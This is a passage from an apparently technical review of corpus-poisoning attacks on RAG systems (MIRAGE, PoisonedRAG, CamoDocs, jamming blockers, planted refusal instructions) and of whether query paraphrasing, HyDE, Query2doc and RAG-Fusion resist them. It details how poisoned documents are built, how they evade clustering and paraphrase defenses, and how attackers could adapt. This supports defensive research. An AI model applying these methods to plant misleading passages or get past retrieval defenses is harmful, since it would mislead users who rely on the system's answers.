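MIRAGE does not need the wording of users' questions, but its main experiments assume that the attacker has guessed their subject. In each trial, the attacker falsifies the fact that answers the test question, and the simulated questions are written to have that same fact as their answer. The average cosine similarity between a test question and its simulated questions was 0.82, compared with 0.43 for the closest set written for another trial. *SPARTA*, using the same embedding model, put the boundary between paraphrases and other text pairs at 0.825. A typical simulated question was therefore about as close to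 the test question as a borderline paraphrase would be.

The attacker also has a copy of the genuine document that the system uses. When Chen and colleagues gave the attacker a paraphrase of that document instead, MIRAGE's success rate over all trials fell from 59 to 52 percent.

### What each step adds

Chen and colleagues added the steps one at a time to measure how much each contributed. They ran 1,000 trials on a collection of about 40,000 biomedical documents, with GPT-4o mini answering from the top five results. The last column shows the share of all trials in which the attack succeeded, calculated by multiplying their published ASR by the retrieval rate.

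| Steps included | Retrieved | Misled, if retrieved | Misled, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal version | 47.2% | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| + listing the document's claims | 60.4% | 52.0% | 31.4% |
| + working questions into the text | 65.6% | 52.3% | 34.3% |
| + refining for retrieval | 74.2% | 60.8% | 45.1% |
| + simulating six kinds of user | 80.3% | 61.4% | 49.3% |
| + refining for persuasion | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |

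Even the minimal version, with no question added, reached the top five in almost half of the trials. Adding questions to the text raised retrieval by only 5 points. Copying the question had a much larger effect in PoisonedRAG on NQ, where it doubled the number of planted passages retrieved.

The last step lowered retrieval by almost 5 points but still added 10 points to overall success, because each retrieved document became more persuasive. Each step's contribution depends partly on the order in which the researchers added them. For instance, refining for retrieval might have achieved more if they had added the six kinds of user first.

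### Why the small drop under paraphrasing is weak evidence

When GPT-4o mini paraphrased each question, MIRAGE's published attack success rate fell from 78.34 to 75.10 percent, and PoisonedRAG's fell from 56.32 to 55.01 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute MIRAGE's resistance to its second stage, which prepares the document for a range of questions.

The table converts their results to counts per 1,000 trials. In each cell, the first number is how often the poisoned document reached the top five, and the second is how often the model also gave the false answer.

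| Attack | No defense | Question paraphrased | Documents paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 757 / 593 | 743 / 558 | 757 / 563 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 696 / 392 | 689 / 379 | 696 / 391 |
| PARADOX | 388 / 252 | 371 / 233 | 388 / 249 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 660 / 248 | 637 / 201 | 660 / 301 |
| Prompt injection | 596 / 232 | 587 / 219 | 596 / 234 |

PoisonedRAG lost 3 percent of its successes when the questions were paraphrased, and MIRAGE lost 6 percent. MIRAGE's second stage therefore can't explain its resistance to paraphrasing, because PoisonedRAG has no such stage and did at least as well.

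A better explanation is that none of the attacks contained the exact wording of the test questions, even before paraphrasing. To compare the attacks on equal terms, Chen and colleagues built all of them on MIRAGE's simulated questions and tested them with real questions that no attacker had seen. PoisonedRAG normally opens with a copy of the target question, but in this test it opened with simulated ones. Paraphrasing therefore replaced one unfamiliar wording with another. The test shows that paraphrasing does little against an attacker who has guessed the subject and prepared for several wordings. It doesn't show how PoisonedRAG would have done on this collection with its usual exact copy, with or without paraphrasing.

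All five attacks still succeeded a little less often after paraphrasing. Some paraphrases may have drifted away from the subject, which would make any document about it harder to retrieve. Zhong and colleagues' attack lost the most, 47 of 248 successes, and most of those losses came after retrieval. The small differences between the other attacks could easily be due to chance.

Paraphrasing the retrieved documents instead of the question reduced MIRAGE's successes by about the same amount, 30 compared with 35. The false claim is part of the document's meaning, so a faithful paraphrase keeps it. The older attack mentioned earlier, which this defense made more successful, is by Zhong and colleagues.

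### Documents with no version of the question in them

CamoDocs gets its documents retrieved entirely through their subject matter. For each target question, a language model writes five short texts that support the correct answer and five that support a false one. The attacker cuts each text in half and joins each truthful half to a false half, which gives ten documents. He then replaces up to 30 tokens in each truthful half to push the documents' vectors apart, and uses a small language model to reject the least readable replacements. The finished documents still contain stray words, such as the names of software products.

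The replacements are a response to filters that look for tight clusters among the retrieved documents. Jung and colleagues show why a copied question makes such clusters hard to avoid. If c is the center of the planted documents' vectors, then

average squared distance to the question = average squared distance to c + (distance from c to the question)²

The documents' spread around their own center therefore can't exceed their distance from the question. If they are very close to the question, they must also be close to each other. To spread the documents out, the attacker has to give up some similarity to the question.

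On HotpotQA, this weakened the attack only slightly. Before any filtering, 94 percent of the documents in the top five were planted. Across seven defenses, the attack succeeded an average of 62 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 55 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models are newer than most of those in earlier tests of paraphrasing.

Jung and colleagues compared CamoDocs with PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a prompt injection attack, all of which normally copy the question. A filter that discards near copies of the question defeats these three attacks, so the researchers made the comparison fairer by using a paraphrase in each attack instead. They also replaced the filter with a language model that looks for both copies and paraphrases, and left six other defenses unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions under each defense.

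| Attack | Exact copy, average ASR over the six | Paraphrase, average ASR over the six | Paraphrase, ASR against the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 49.9% | 49.9% | 8.2% |
| CorruptRAG | 50.9% | 50.2% | 6.3% |
| Prompt injection | 36.1% | 34.1% | 8.0% |
| CamoDocs (contains neither) | 58.4% | 58.4% | 72.9% |

CamoDocs averaged 60 percent across all seven defenses, while the attacks that carried a paraphrase averaged 30 to 44 percent. The detector, which has almost nothing to find in a CamoDocs document, accounts for 9 to 10 points of CamoDocs's lead over each of these attacks. That is more than half of its lead over PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, but less than a third of its lead over prompt injection, which also did much worse than CamoDocs against the other six defenses.

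The first two columns are more relevant to query paraphrasing because they compare an exact copy of the question with a paraphrase. The planted documents held the paraphrase and the system searched with the original question, whereas the usual defense paraphrases the question before searching. For PoisonedRAG, the change made no difference on average, and results under the individual defenses moved by less than 3 points. The only large drop was for prompt injection, where success fell from 70 to 57 percent when a second model reranked the results by reading each document together with the question.

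Jung and colleagues also tested paraphrasing as a defense, using GPT-4o mini to reword the questions. The three older attacks still carried exact copies of the original questions. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 66.1 percent of questions, prompt injection on 65.0 percent and CorruptRAG on 84.9 percent. CamoDocs succeeded on 76.2 percent.

They give no results without a defense, but a second defense in the same test can serve as a baseline. It discards documents with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The researchers set the cutoff at the highest value in any clean document, about 20,500. CamoDocs documents average about 400 on GPT-2, and ordinary prose should score lower still, so the filter probably removed almost nothing. With the filter in place of rewording, the four success rates were 65.1, 63.7, 85.5 and 75.9 percent. These differ from the rates under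 rewording by at most 1.3 points, so rewording appears to have had no measurable effect.

Unlike Chen and colleagues' experiment, this one included exact matches that paraphrasing could break. However, it used HotpotQA, where rewording has had the least effect in other tests because a false text on the right subject usually reaches the top five even without an exact match. The attacker also planted ten PoisonedRAG documents per question. The same comparison on MS-MARCO, with one planted document, would have better tested whether paraphrasing can work.

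### What the attacker gives up

An attack succeeds much less often when it has to cover more questions. Chen and colleagues also ran a harder version of their experiment, in which one poisoned document had to work for questions about any fact in the genuine document. The table gives the share of all trials in which the model supported the false claim.

| Collection | MIRAGE, one fact | MIRAGE, any fact | PoisonedRAG, one fact | PoisonedRAG, any fact |
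|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 59.3% | 18.8% | 39.2% | 8.5% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 95.5% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 16.8% |
| TiEBe (news events) | 74.8% | 15.7% | 54.3% | 11.8% |

MIRAGE's success rate fell by more than two-thirds on every collection, and on FinQA its lead over PoisonedRAG almost disappeared. On BioASQ and FinQA, the planted document reached the top five in only about 40 percent of trials, which fits the calculation for passages aimed at loosely related questions. On TiEBe, which has only about 3,100 documents and so gives a planted one little competition, it was still retrieved 90 percent of the time, but the model's answer usually did not support the false claim.

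Leaving out the question also makes the attack less effective, except on HotpotQA. Jung and colleagues tested CamoDocs with and without the target question at the start of each document. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B with a filter that discards the two most unusual of the five retrieved documents. Results for two other answering models were within about 3 points of these.

| Question set | ASR without the question | ASR with the question |
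|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| NQ | 41.7% | 71.3% |
| MS-MARCO | 24.5% | 69.8% |

These attacks also require more preparation than copying a question, which takes almost no time. A CamoDocs document takes about 3 minutes to build on one GPU, or 32 minutes for the ten that target one question. MIRAGE may write and score more than 100 revisions of a single document. In both cases, the attacker does this work once, before planting anything.

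The CamoDocs comparison also suggests an upper limit on how much rewording can help against an attacker who copies the question. Even if the new wording made the copied question useless for retrieval, the rest of the document would still be on the subject. With ten documents planted per question, the attack would still succeed on about 25 percent of questions in MS-MARCO, 42 percent in NQ and 76 percent in HotpotQA.

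## Does expanding the question or searching with several versions protect better?

A paraphrase keeps the search close to the target question, so the search can usually still retrieve a poisoned passage on the right subject. Query expansion, trained rewriters and searching with several versions can change the search much more, though their designers meant them to improve search results, not to resist attacks. There appears to be no published test of corpus poisoning against the best-known of these methods, HyDE, Query2doc, Rewrite-Retrieve-Read and RAG-Fusion, so the discussion of them below is inferred from how they score passages.

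### Searching with a draft answer

HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, asks a language model to answer the question in a short passage before any search takes place. The draft may be wrong. The system embeds it and looks for stored passages close to it, on the theory that a real answer looks more like an invented answer than like a question. In the original design, the model writes N drafts, h₁ to h_N, and the system searches with the mean of their vectors and the question's own:

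v = (1/(N+1)) × [E(q) + E(h₁) + … + E(h_N)]

When scores are dot products, a passage's score against this mean is the average of its scores against the question and all the drafts. The table shows an example with one draft and invented scores.

| Passage | Score against question | Score against draft | HyDE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied question plus an unrelated instruction | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
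| Fluent false answer | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Clean passage | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The copied question falls from first place to last because it looks like a question, and the search now partly looks for text resembling an answer. HyDE should therefore protect better than paraphrasing against passages like HijackRAG's, which never reached the top five without their copy of the question. More drafts would strengthen the effect, since the question makes up half of the average with one draft and a ninth with eight.

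The fluent false answer still ranks above the clean passage, and HyDE may even help it. HyDE's draft and PoisonedRAG's misleading text are both short, model-written answers to the same question. They could differ in little more than a name, such as "Tim Cook" instead of "Sam Altman", and a retriever that compares overall meaning may score them almost equally. If the model can't answer the question correctly, its draft might even contain the attacker's answer. A black-box PoisonedRAG passage contains both a copy of the question and a fluent false answer, so HyDE would weaken the match with the copied question and strengthen the match with the false answer. It is hard to say which effect would be larger without a test.

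### Adding text and training a rewriter

Query2doc, which Microsoft researchers published in 2023, also has a model write a draft passage, but it appends the draft to the question. For BM25, it repeats the question several times so that the longer draft doesn't outweigh it. A poisoned passage that opens with the question therefore still scores for matching every word of it, and the repetition raises that score.

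*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that when planted documents contained the full question, the copy largely determined how they affected BM25's rankings, whatever text came after it. With BGE-small, a dense retriever, adding text after the copied question did no more damage to the search results than the question alone. The experiment did not involve query expansion, but Query2doc keeps the original question in the query, so a copied question would still have an advantage. The draft that Query2doc appends also raises the scores of passages with related terms, which clean passages and fluent false ones both contain. Query2doc is therefore probably weaker than paraphrasing against a copied question.

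A third approach trains a model to rewrite questions. In Rewrite-Retrieve-Read (Ma et al., 2023), a small language model turns the question into a search query and is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the answering model gives the correct answer. If all the training searches use clean sources, the rewriter doesn't learn to avoid poisoned passages. A developer could plant poisoned passages during training, and the rewriter might then learn wordings that don't retrieve them, but only for the attacks it had seen. An attacker could also write new passages that target the finished rewriter.

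Such a rewriter may reduce a question to keywords. This discards most of the original wording, but a planted document that copies the question still contains every keyword taken from it. The stress-testing experiment also suggests that a partial match can be enough for retrieval. On a set of long scientific claims, documents containing on average only 20 to 40 percent of the query's terms still often appeared in the results. However, the partial wording was in the planted document in that experiment, whereas in a keyword search it is in the query.

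### How the merging rule decides the outcome

RAG-Fusion uses a language model to write several versions of the question, searches with each and merges the ranked lists. The extra searches could help or hurt the defender, depending on how the system merges the results.

Suppose the system searches with five versions, and each search retrieves a given poisoned passage with probability 0.7. If the system keeps every passage that any search returns (the union), the passage gets in unless all five searches miss it:

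1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998

If the system keeps only passages that at least three searches return, the poisoned passage gets through with probability 0.837. If all five must return it, the probability falls to 0.7⁵ = 0.168. Depending on how many searches must return a passage, the same five searches can make the poisoned passage almost certain to appear or keep it out about five times in six.

These figures assume that the searches are independent, but searches using real versions of a question are not. The versions share a meaning and usually share names and technical terms, and the poisoned passage competes against the same clean passages each time. A poisoned passage that leads by a wide margin will appear in all five lists, while one that barely qualifies may miss several. The table compares three cases, each with an average probability of 0.7 per search. In the middle column, the probability per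 search is 0.95 for half of the target questions and 0.45 for the other half.

| Rule for keeping a passage | Independent searches | Questions differ (0.95 or 0.45) | All searches agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five lists | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.700 |
| At least three lists | 0.837 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
| All five lists | 0.168 | 0.396 | 0.700 |

In the middle case, requiring all five lists still helps, but the poisoned passage gets in more than twice as often as it would if the searches were independent. If all the searches agree, merging makes no difference. The averages that Zou and colleagues published for their five paraphrases don't show how strongly real versions agree.

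Strict rules also remove clean passages. If each of five independent searches retrieves a clean passage with probability 0.5, the passage appears in all five lists with probability 0.031. The poisoned passage was 1.4 times as likely as the clean one to appear in a single search, but it is 5.4 times as likely to appear in all five. Requiring agreement favors whichever passage the searches retrieve more consistently, which could easily be a fluent false answer written for exactly this subject. The rule helps the defender when the poisoned passage is retrieved less consistently than the clean one, for instance because it relies on a token string fitted to one wording.

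RAG-Fusion merges its lists by reciprocal rank fusion, a formula that Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher proposed in 2009. Each passage receives a score from every list it appears in, and the system adds them up:

fusion score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank)

The constant 60 makes the rule work much like a vote. A poisoned passage that ranks first in one list and is missing from the others scores 1/61, or 0.016. A clean passage that ranks tenth in two lists scores 2/70, or 0.029, so it ranks higher. But a poisoned passage that ranks third in all five lists scores 5/63, or 0.079, which beats a clean passage that ranks first in four lists and is missing from the fifth (4/61, or 0.066). Fusion should therefore work against a poisoned passage that matches only one wording of the question, but do little against one that matches most questions on the subject.

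The number of passages the system keeps after merging also matters. A union of five top-5 lists can contain up to 25 passages, which makes a poisoned passage more likely to reach the model. The extra passages may be clean and compete with it, but if the attacker has planted several passages, more of those might be included too. Many systems also search with the original question, and a union then keeps every poisoned passage that an ordinary search would have retrieved.

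A system can also generate several versions of the question but search with only one. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) tests its attack on a system that picks at random from five paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The random choice makes the exact wording harder for an attacker to predict, but the poisoned passage in the example above would still get in with probability 0.7, the same as for a single paraphrase.

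Search results from different kinds of retriever should overlap less than results from different wordings of the same question. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) combined BM25 with vector search, which blocked all of its attacks that used gradient-optimized document pairs. This fits the earlier point that tokens fitted to an embedding model add little to a document's word-matching score. A document containing a copy of the question scores well with both retrievers, so the combination would probably not stop black-box PoisonedRAG.

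### Treating disagreement between searches as a warning

A system could also use several searches to detect poisoned passages. If a passage ranks first for the user's wording but disappears from the results for every paraphrase, someone may have built it for that wording. No published defense appears to reword a question and flag passages this way, but two use related signals.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, study attacks that make a model's answers more prejudiced, for instance about women or older people. Their defense creates variants of a search by adding random noise to the question's vector, without changing its words. It pools the results of the original and noisy searches and scores each passage by how often it appears and how high it ranks:

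score = w₁ × (share of searches that return the passage) + w₂ / (average rank in those searches)

The model receives the passages with the highest scores. Wang and colleagues reason that passages optimized for one query vector are unlikely to rank highly for all the noisy ones. They report good performance for their defenses, which also include telling the model to be fair and picking the fairest of several answers.

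For realistic amounts of noise, the geometry gives a reason to doubt the retrieval part. Adding noise of strength δ to each coordinate of the question's vector changes the margin between a poisoned passage p and a clean passage d by a random amount. Its standard deviation is

δ × distance(p, d)

E5-base, one of the retrievers in their attack experiments, produces vectors with 768 numbers. With δ at 0.01 and a vector of length 1, the noisy vector has a cosine of about 0.96 with the original, so the noise moves the vector about as far as a mild paraphrase would. In the earlier example, p and d were 0.775 apart, so the margin would typically change by only 0.008, and a poisoned passage would almost never lose a lead of 0.03. Stronger noise could remove the lead but would also push the search away from what the user asked. A real paraphrase moves the question in directions that depend on its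 wording, so it might reveal more than noise does.

The scoring rule also has a weakness. It averages a passage's rank only over the searches that return it, so a passage that ranks first in one search and appears in no others gets the highest possible rank score. With equal weights and six searches, that passage scores 0.58 overall, while a clean passage that ranks third in four of the six scores 0.50.

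*ProGRank* (2026) leaves the question's wording unchanged and tests whether the match between question and passage is stable. It compares the two repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the encoder or hiding some of the passage's tokens. It then measures how much the gradients of the similarity score vary and uses this to adjust the ranking. The method assumes that instability is a useful signal across different attacks, but not that every poisoned passage is unstable. It needs access to the retriever's internals, which a developer using an embedding model through an API would not have.

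A detector based on paraphrases would miss many poisoned passages. On NQ, 83 percent of the black-box PoisonedRAG passages still reached the top five after a paraphrase, so comparing the search results before and after paraphrasing would usually not expose them. An attacker who fits a passage to the mean of several wordings would make it look even more consistent.

The detector would also raise false alarms. In the jamming experiments, paraphrasing a query sometimes lost the answer even with no poison in the collection, probably in part because clean passages had dropped out of the results. Deleting every passage with an unstable rank would therefore remove useful ones too. Lowering the scores of unstable passages, or asking the answering model to check them against other sources, would be safer.

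### What happened in systems that search differently

The closest published measurements come from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, who tested six elaborate RAG systems against poisoned passages built for an ordinary one. Four of the six are most relevant here.

SuRe, which is called a branching system, searches once and branches over answers. It generates several candidates, summarizes the evidence for each and picks the best supported. IRCoT searches and drafts a response. If the draft doesn't contain an answer, IRCoT searches again with the draft as the query. FLARE first answers from the model's memory and searches only if the model's confidence is low. RQ-RAG decides whether to search, splits the question into sub-questions and resolves ambiguities, so it is the closest in the benchmark to searching with several versions of the question.

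The table gives the results on NQ. In each cell, the first number is the attack success rate and the second is the share of correct answers.

| Attack | Ordinary RAG | SuRe | IRCoT | FLARE | RQ-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% / 27% | 48% / 34% | 60% / 27% | 11% / 65% | 70% / 26% |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 64% / 25% | 48% / 33% | 64% / 24% | 11% / 65% | 66% / 23% |
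| Prompt injection (black-box) | 94% / 2% | 67% / 22% | 94% / 3% | 4% / 67% | 71% / 17% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% / 6% | 47% / 43% | 85% / 5% | 4% / 65% | 63% / 18% |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% / 15% | 47% / 44% | 85% / 15% | 2% / 79% | 2% / 59% |
| Optimized jamming blocker | 59% / 29% | 4% / 69% | 62% / 26% | 3% / 78% | 0% / 58% |

Splitting the question did not protect against PoisonedRAG. The black-box attack did 8 points better against RQ-RAG than against ordinary RAG, though with 100 target questions that difference could be due to chance. CorruptRAG and prompt injection did worse but still succeeded on more than 60 percent of questions.

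Under the planted instruction to refuse, RQ-RAG refused only 2 percent of the time, but another 39 percent of its answers were wrong in some other way and only 59 percent were correct. The low refusal rate therefore overstates how well it protects. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many poisoned passages reached the model in these systems, so the gains may come from how RQ-RAG writes its answers rather than from what it retrieves.

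IRCoT's results are almost identical to those of ordinary RAG, probably because its first search uses the original question. When a loop starts this way, poisoned passages from the first search can lead the model to give the false answer, which can end the loop before another search.

FLARE, which searches only when necessary, resisted the attacks best, and Zhang and colleagues consider this approach a promising defense. But FLARE's accuracy hardly changed from one false-answer attack to another, which suggests that it usually answered from memory. It answered 64 to 68 percent of questions correctly under attack, while ordinary RAG answered 82 percent of the same kind of questions correctly without an attack. A system that rarely searches loses much of the benefit of RAG, especially on recent or specialized subjects that the model hasn't learned.

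The benchmark's expanded collections also complicate the comparison. On the medium expansion of NQ, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 24 percent of questions with RQ-RAG and 11 percent with ordinary RAG. However, the correct texts that Zhang and colleagues added to these collections begin with a copy of the target question, as the poisoned passages do. This gives them the same advantage in a search with the original wording, which correct passages in a real collection would rarely have. The large protective effect of the expansions therefore depends partly on the copied questions.

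### Stronger rewording and the benchmark's verdict on paraphrasing

The benchmark's experiment with a chat system offers better evidence that a large change of wording can keep poisoned passages out. The language model that wrote the conversations was told to word the last question very differently from the target and to use pronouns for things already mentioned. Before searching, the system changed that question only enough for the question to make sense on its own.

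The F1 score of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 0.96 to 0.65, a much larger drop than a single paraphrase caused in the original test on NQ, but about three of the five PoisonedRAG passages still reached the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 62 to 44 percent, and correct answers rose from 27 to 49 percent. For optimized jamming blockers, F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.23. The retrieval figures are more informative than the answer figures because the model that wrote the conversations had seen the correct answer and may have put hints into the earlier turns.

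Zhang and colleagues judge ordinary paraphrasing "largely ineffective" overall, although it did better on some question sets than on NQ. It reduced the success rate of white-box PoisonedRAG from 78 to 65 percent on MS-MARCO and from 68 to 54 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The largest drop was for AgentPoison, one of the attacks that rely on a trigger in the user's question. Paraphrasing cut its success rate on NQ from 99 to 48 percent, presumably because it often removed or altered the trigger.

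For jamming, the benchmark contradicts the strong result Shafran and colleagues reported. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate of optimized blockers only from 59 to 55 percent on NQ, and on HotpotQA the rate rose from 69 to 73 percent. The number of blockers may explain the difference. Shafran and colleagues planted one per question, which left up to four clean passages that could supply an answer once the blocker's tokens stopped working. In the benchmark, blockers made up most of the top five passages before paraphrasing. If many stay there, the model may say "I don't know" because it has few clean passages to answer from. An attacker could therefore undo much of paraphrasing's protection by planting more blockers.

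### An agent that writes its own searches

Zou and colleagues also tested PoisonedRAG on an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and chooses what to look up. The agent used the ReAct framework, alternating between writing out its reasoning, taking an action and reading the result. It could search the collection or give its final answer. In the paper's example, the agent writes that it needs the number of episodes in a season of a television series, then searches only for "Chicago Fire Season 4".

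The black-box attack against the agent succeeded on 72 percent of questions from NQ, 58 percent from HotpotQA and 52 percent from MS-MARCO. These rates are 25 to 41 points lower than against basic RAG with PaLM 2. Paraphrasing caused much smaller drops, so the agent's own search queries might explain the difference.

Other differences could explain much of the gap. The agent can search several times, so it may find clean passages that a single search would miss, and it reasons about each result. It may also reach its maximum number of steps without answering, which counts as a failed attack but doesn't help the user. Zou and colleagues give no retrieval scores for the agent, so we can't tell how often its searches missed the poisoned passages.

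The same paper tests two other systems that retrieved poisoned passages as often as basic RAG did. Self-RAG uses a model trained to draw on retrieved text only when needed and to criticize its own answers, while CRAG uses a small model to judge whether the retrieved passages are relevant. The black-box attack success rate was 12 to 23 points lower for these systems than for basic RAG. Changes after retrieval could therefore account for a large part of the agent's resistance, particularly on NQ, where the success rate fell by 25 points for the agent and by 19 and 20 points for these two systems.

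The HotpotQA result is the hardest to attribute to lost wording, because the misleading text hardly needed a copied question to be retrieved. An agent usually answers a HotpotQA question by looking up one fact at a time. Its first search may be about a different person or place than the poisoned passage, and the clean passages it returns could lead the agent to the correct answer. If so, the agent benefited from searching for different information, and a paraphrase of the whole question can't provide that benefit.

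## Is rewriting worth adding to a system that has other defenses?

A system that rewrites questions rewrites all of them, but an attacker targets only a few, so most of the burden falls on people whose questions nobody has attacked. Rewriting improves these people's search results on some collections, where any protection against poisoning is an added benefit, but it makes their results worse on others.

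### Delay and changes of meaning

Rewriting a question takes a call to a language model before the search can begin. *Better Together* (Shanian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of rewriting on a strong search system that already had a reranker. On two collections of web questions, rewriting added 9 to 18 times the runtime of the plain search. This comparison leaves out the time a RAG system needs to write its answer, so a user's total wait would grow by a smaller factor. On a third collection, of about 512,000 business documents, the search itself took so long that the extra call added relatively little to the runtime.

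Rewording a question may also make retrieval worse. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) applied ten automatic rewording methods to 243 test questions. Variations that kept the meaning lowered nDCG@10, a measure of how high relevant passages rank, by about 20 percent on average. Misspellings lowered it the most. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.08 on one question set and 0.03 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

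The researchers also read the paraphrases and accepted only 36 to 63 percent as usable, depending on the method. Some of the rest only repeated the question, and others changed its meaning, such as by turning "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". A current language model would not make that mistake. The experiments used BM25 followed by rerankers, so they provide little evidence about dense retrieval.

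Current models make subtler mistakes. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) had a small model, Ministral 8B, rewrite questions with an instruction to keep the intent, improve clarity and add relevant context. On FiQA, a set of questions about finance, nDCG@10 fell by an average of 9.0 percent across four dense retrievers. With one of those retrievers, 35 percent of the questions got worse results and 19 percent got better ones. For that retriever, nDCG@10 fell by 10.3 percent with Ministral's rewrites and 7.7 percent with GPT-4o-mini's.

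In one case, the model changed a question about whether one can "transfer" stock into a Roth IRA, a US retirement account, to ask how to "rollover" stock. These are different procedures, and the relevant document, which used only "transfer", dropped out of the top ten. In another, the model turned a personal finance question about "taking over payments" into one about e-commerce platforms. It also narrowed a general question about printing the 1099 tax form to one version of the form, the 1099-NEC.

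A stricter instruction prevents some of this. When Kotte told the model to keep every name, number, acronym and technical term and to add no new conditions, the share of FiQA questions with worse results fell from 35.3 to 23.6 percent. When the instruction encouraged the model to expand and clarify freely, the share rose to 42.4 percent. But the strict instruction presumably protects less against poisoning, because it moves the question's vector less and lets a poisoned passage keep more of its lead over other passages. No published test appears to compare strict and free rewording on both search quality and protection from poisoning.

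### Where rewriting improves the search

Kotte found the opposite effect on TREC-COVID, the collection of coronavirus papers. Most of the papers use "COVID-19", but some of the test questions use older names. Changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" in one question raised its nDCG@10 from 0.32 to 0.87. The average gain was 5.1 percent, although one of the four retrievers did slightly worse, and with only 50 questions the gain could be partly due to chance.

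Kotte concludes that rewriting helps when it moves a question toward the collection's usual vocabulary and hurts when it moves the question away. About 95 percent of the FiQA rewrites replaced some words, whether or not the results improved, so replacing words is not harmful in itself. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the strict instruction reduced the overlap between questions and relevant documents slightly more than the original instruction did, yet harmed fewer questions.

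Shanian and colleagues also got mixed results. Rewording queries with synonyms raised nDCG@10 from 59.3 to 67.3 out of 100 on AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous questions drawn from NQ, but lowered it from 84.2 to 80.3 on HotpotQA. Searching with questions about related subjects or with comparison questions gave nearly the same scores as synonyms on both sets, so the changes may come more from how the system merges results than from the new wording. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) reports that rewriting in the style of HyDE with GPT-4o is generally beneficial, and that deciding case by case works best.

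The next table shows these results alongside how often planted texts reached the top five in Chang and colleagues' test, before and after paraphrasing, when the attacker had not prepared for paraphrasing. The clean results for HotpotQA and AmbigNQ come from Shanian and colleagues' synonym method, and the other clean results come from Kotte.

| Collection | Change in clean nDCG@10 | Planted texts retrieved |
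|---|---|---|
| FiQA | −9.0% | 98–100% → above 90% |
| HotpotQA | −4.7% | 98–100% → above 90% |
| SciFact | +0.3% | 98–100% → above 90% |
| NQ (clean result from AmbigNQ) | +13.5% | 98–100% → above 90% |
| TREC-COVID | +5.1% | 87.6% → about 44% |

TREC-COVID was the only dataset where rewording both improved ordinary results and kept out many planted texts. The two effects may be related, because if a new wording is closer to the collection's vocabulary, clean papers score higher and more of them can outrank a planted text. This is only a guess, since the experiments used different retrievers and rewording models. The protection also shrinks if the attacker prepares for rewording. On FiQA, rewording makes answers to ordinary questions worse, and the system still retrieves nearly all the planted texts.

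### The best way to improve search protects less

In Shanian and colleagues' experiments, the largest gains came from searching with both the original question and rewritten versions, then merging the results. On the business documents, the plain search put at least one relevant document in the top ten for 39.2 percent of questions. Merging it with three other methods raised that to 51.7 percent. Searching more thoroughly with the original question alone produced only about 40 percent of that gain, so most of the gain came from retrieving different documents with different versions of the question.

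Their merging rule scores each document by its highest similarity to any version of the question. If the original question is one of those versions, a passage that copies it keeps its full score. The passage can still drop out of the results if the other versions bring in enough clean documents with higher scores.

The researchers also simulated a router meant to save money by adding a Query2doc search only when the reranker scores the plain search's best result below 0.65. On the business documents, the router triggered the second search for 39 percent of questions and achieved about half of the gain from using it every time. On HotpotQA, it triggered the second search for only 1.2 percent of questions.

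The router described by Shanian and colleagues skips rewriting when the reranker gives the top result of the original search a high score, so it could fail to protect against poisoned passages. A passage that opens with the user's exact question and then appears to answer it would probably get a high score, and the query would not be rewritten. Shanian and colleagues did not test the router on poisoned collections, but a developer who wants protection should not make rewriting depend on the original search's top score.

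### How much rewriting weakens copied wording

Rewriting might also correct a general fault in dense retrievers, which tend to favor passages that repeat the question's words. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested this with pairs of documents that contain the same fact, one in the question's words and the other in different words. They also tested preferences for short documents, for documents with the answer near the start, and for documents that repeat a name. The difference between the two scores in a pair is the margin defined earlier, and they summarized 200 pairs with a t-statistic:

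t = average margin / (standard deviation of the margins / √200)

Across six retrievers and all four preferences, rewriting by a language model lowered the average size of t from 8.72 to 4.02. For copied wording alone, the rewriting and expansion methods tested lowered it by 39 percent on average.

The t statistic can fall even if the favored document's average lead does not. Goyal and colleagues attribute the effect of simple rewriting to more variable scores. If the standard deviation doubles while the average margin stays the same, t halves, and the favored document outscores the other less reliably. If the margins followed a bell curve, a t of 8.72 would mean that the other document scored higher in about 27 percent of pairs, and a t of 4.02 would mean about 39 percent. HyDE and Query2doc lowered t less, but did so by making scores depend less on these surface features.

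That gain would be useful for clean search but may not carry over to poisoned passages. Goyal and colleagues found that simple rewriting failed when several of the preferences favored the same document. A black-box PoisonedRAG passage is short, starts with the question's words, and often repeats the name of its subject, so several of these preferences favor it at once. The preference for short documents also remained the strongest of the four after rewriting.

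### When a small protection is worth the cost

A developer deciding whether to paraphrase needs to know how it affects accuracy when nothing is poisoned. *Confundo* doesn't report this, and neither do Zou and colleagues for PoisonedRAG. Shafran and colleagues come closer in their jamming experiments, where they counted the answers that paraphrasing lost and gained on a clean collection.

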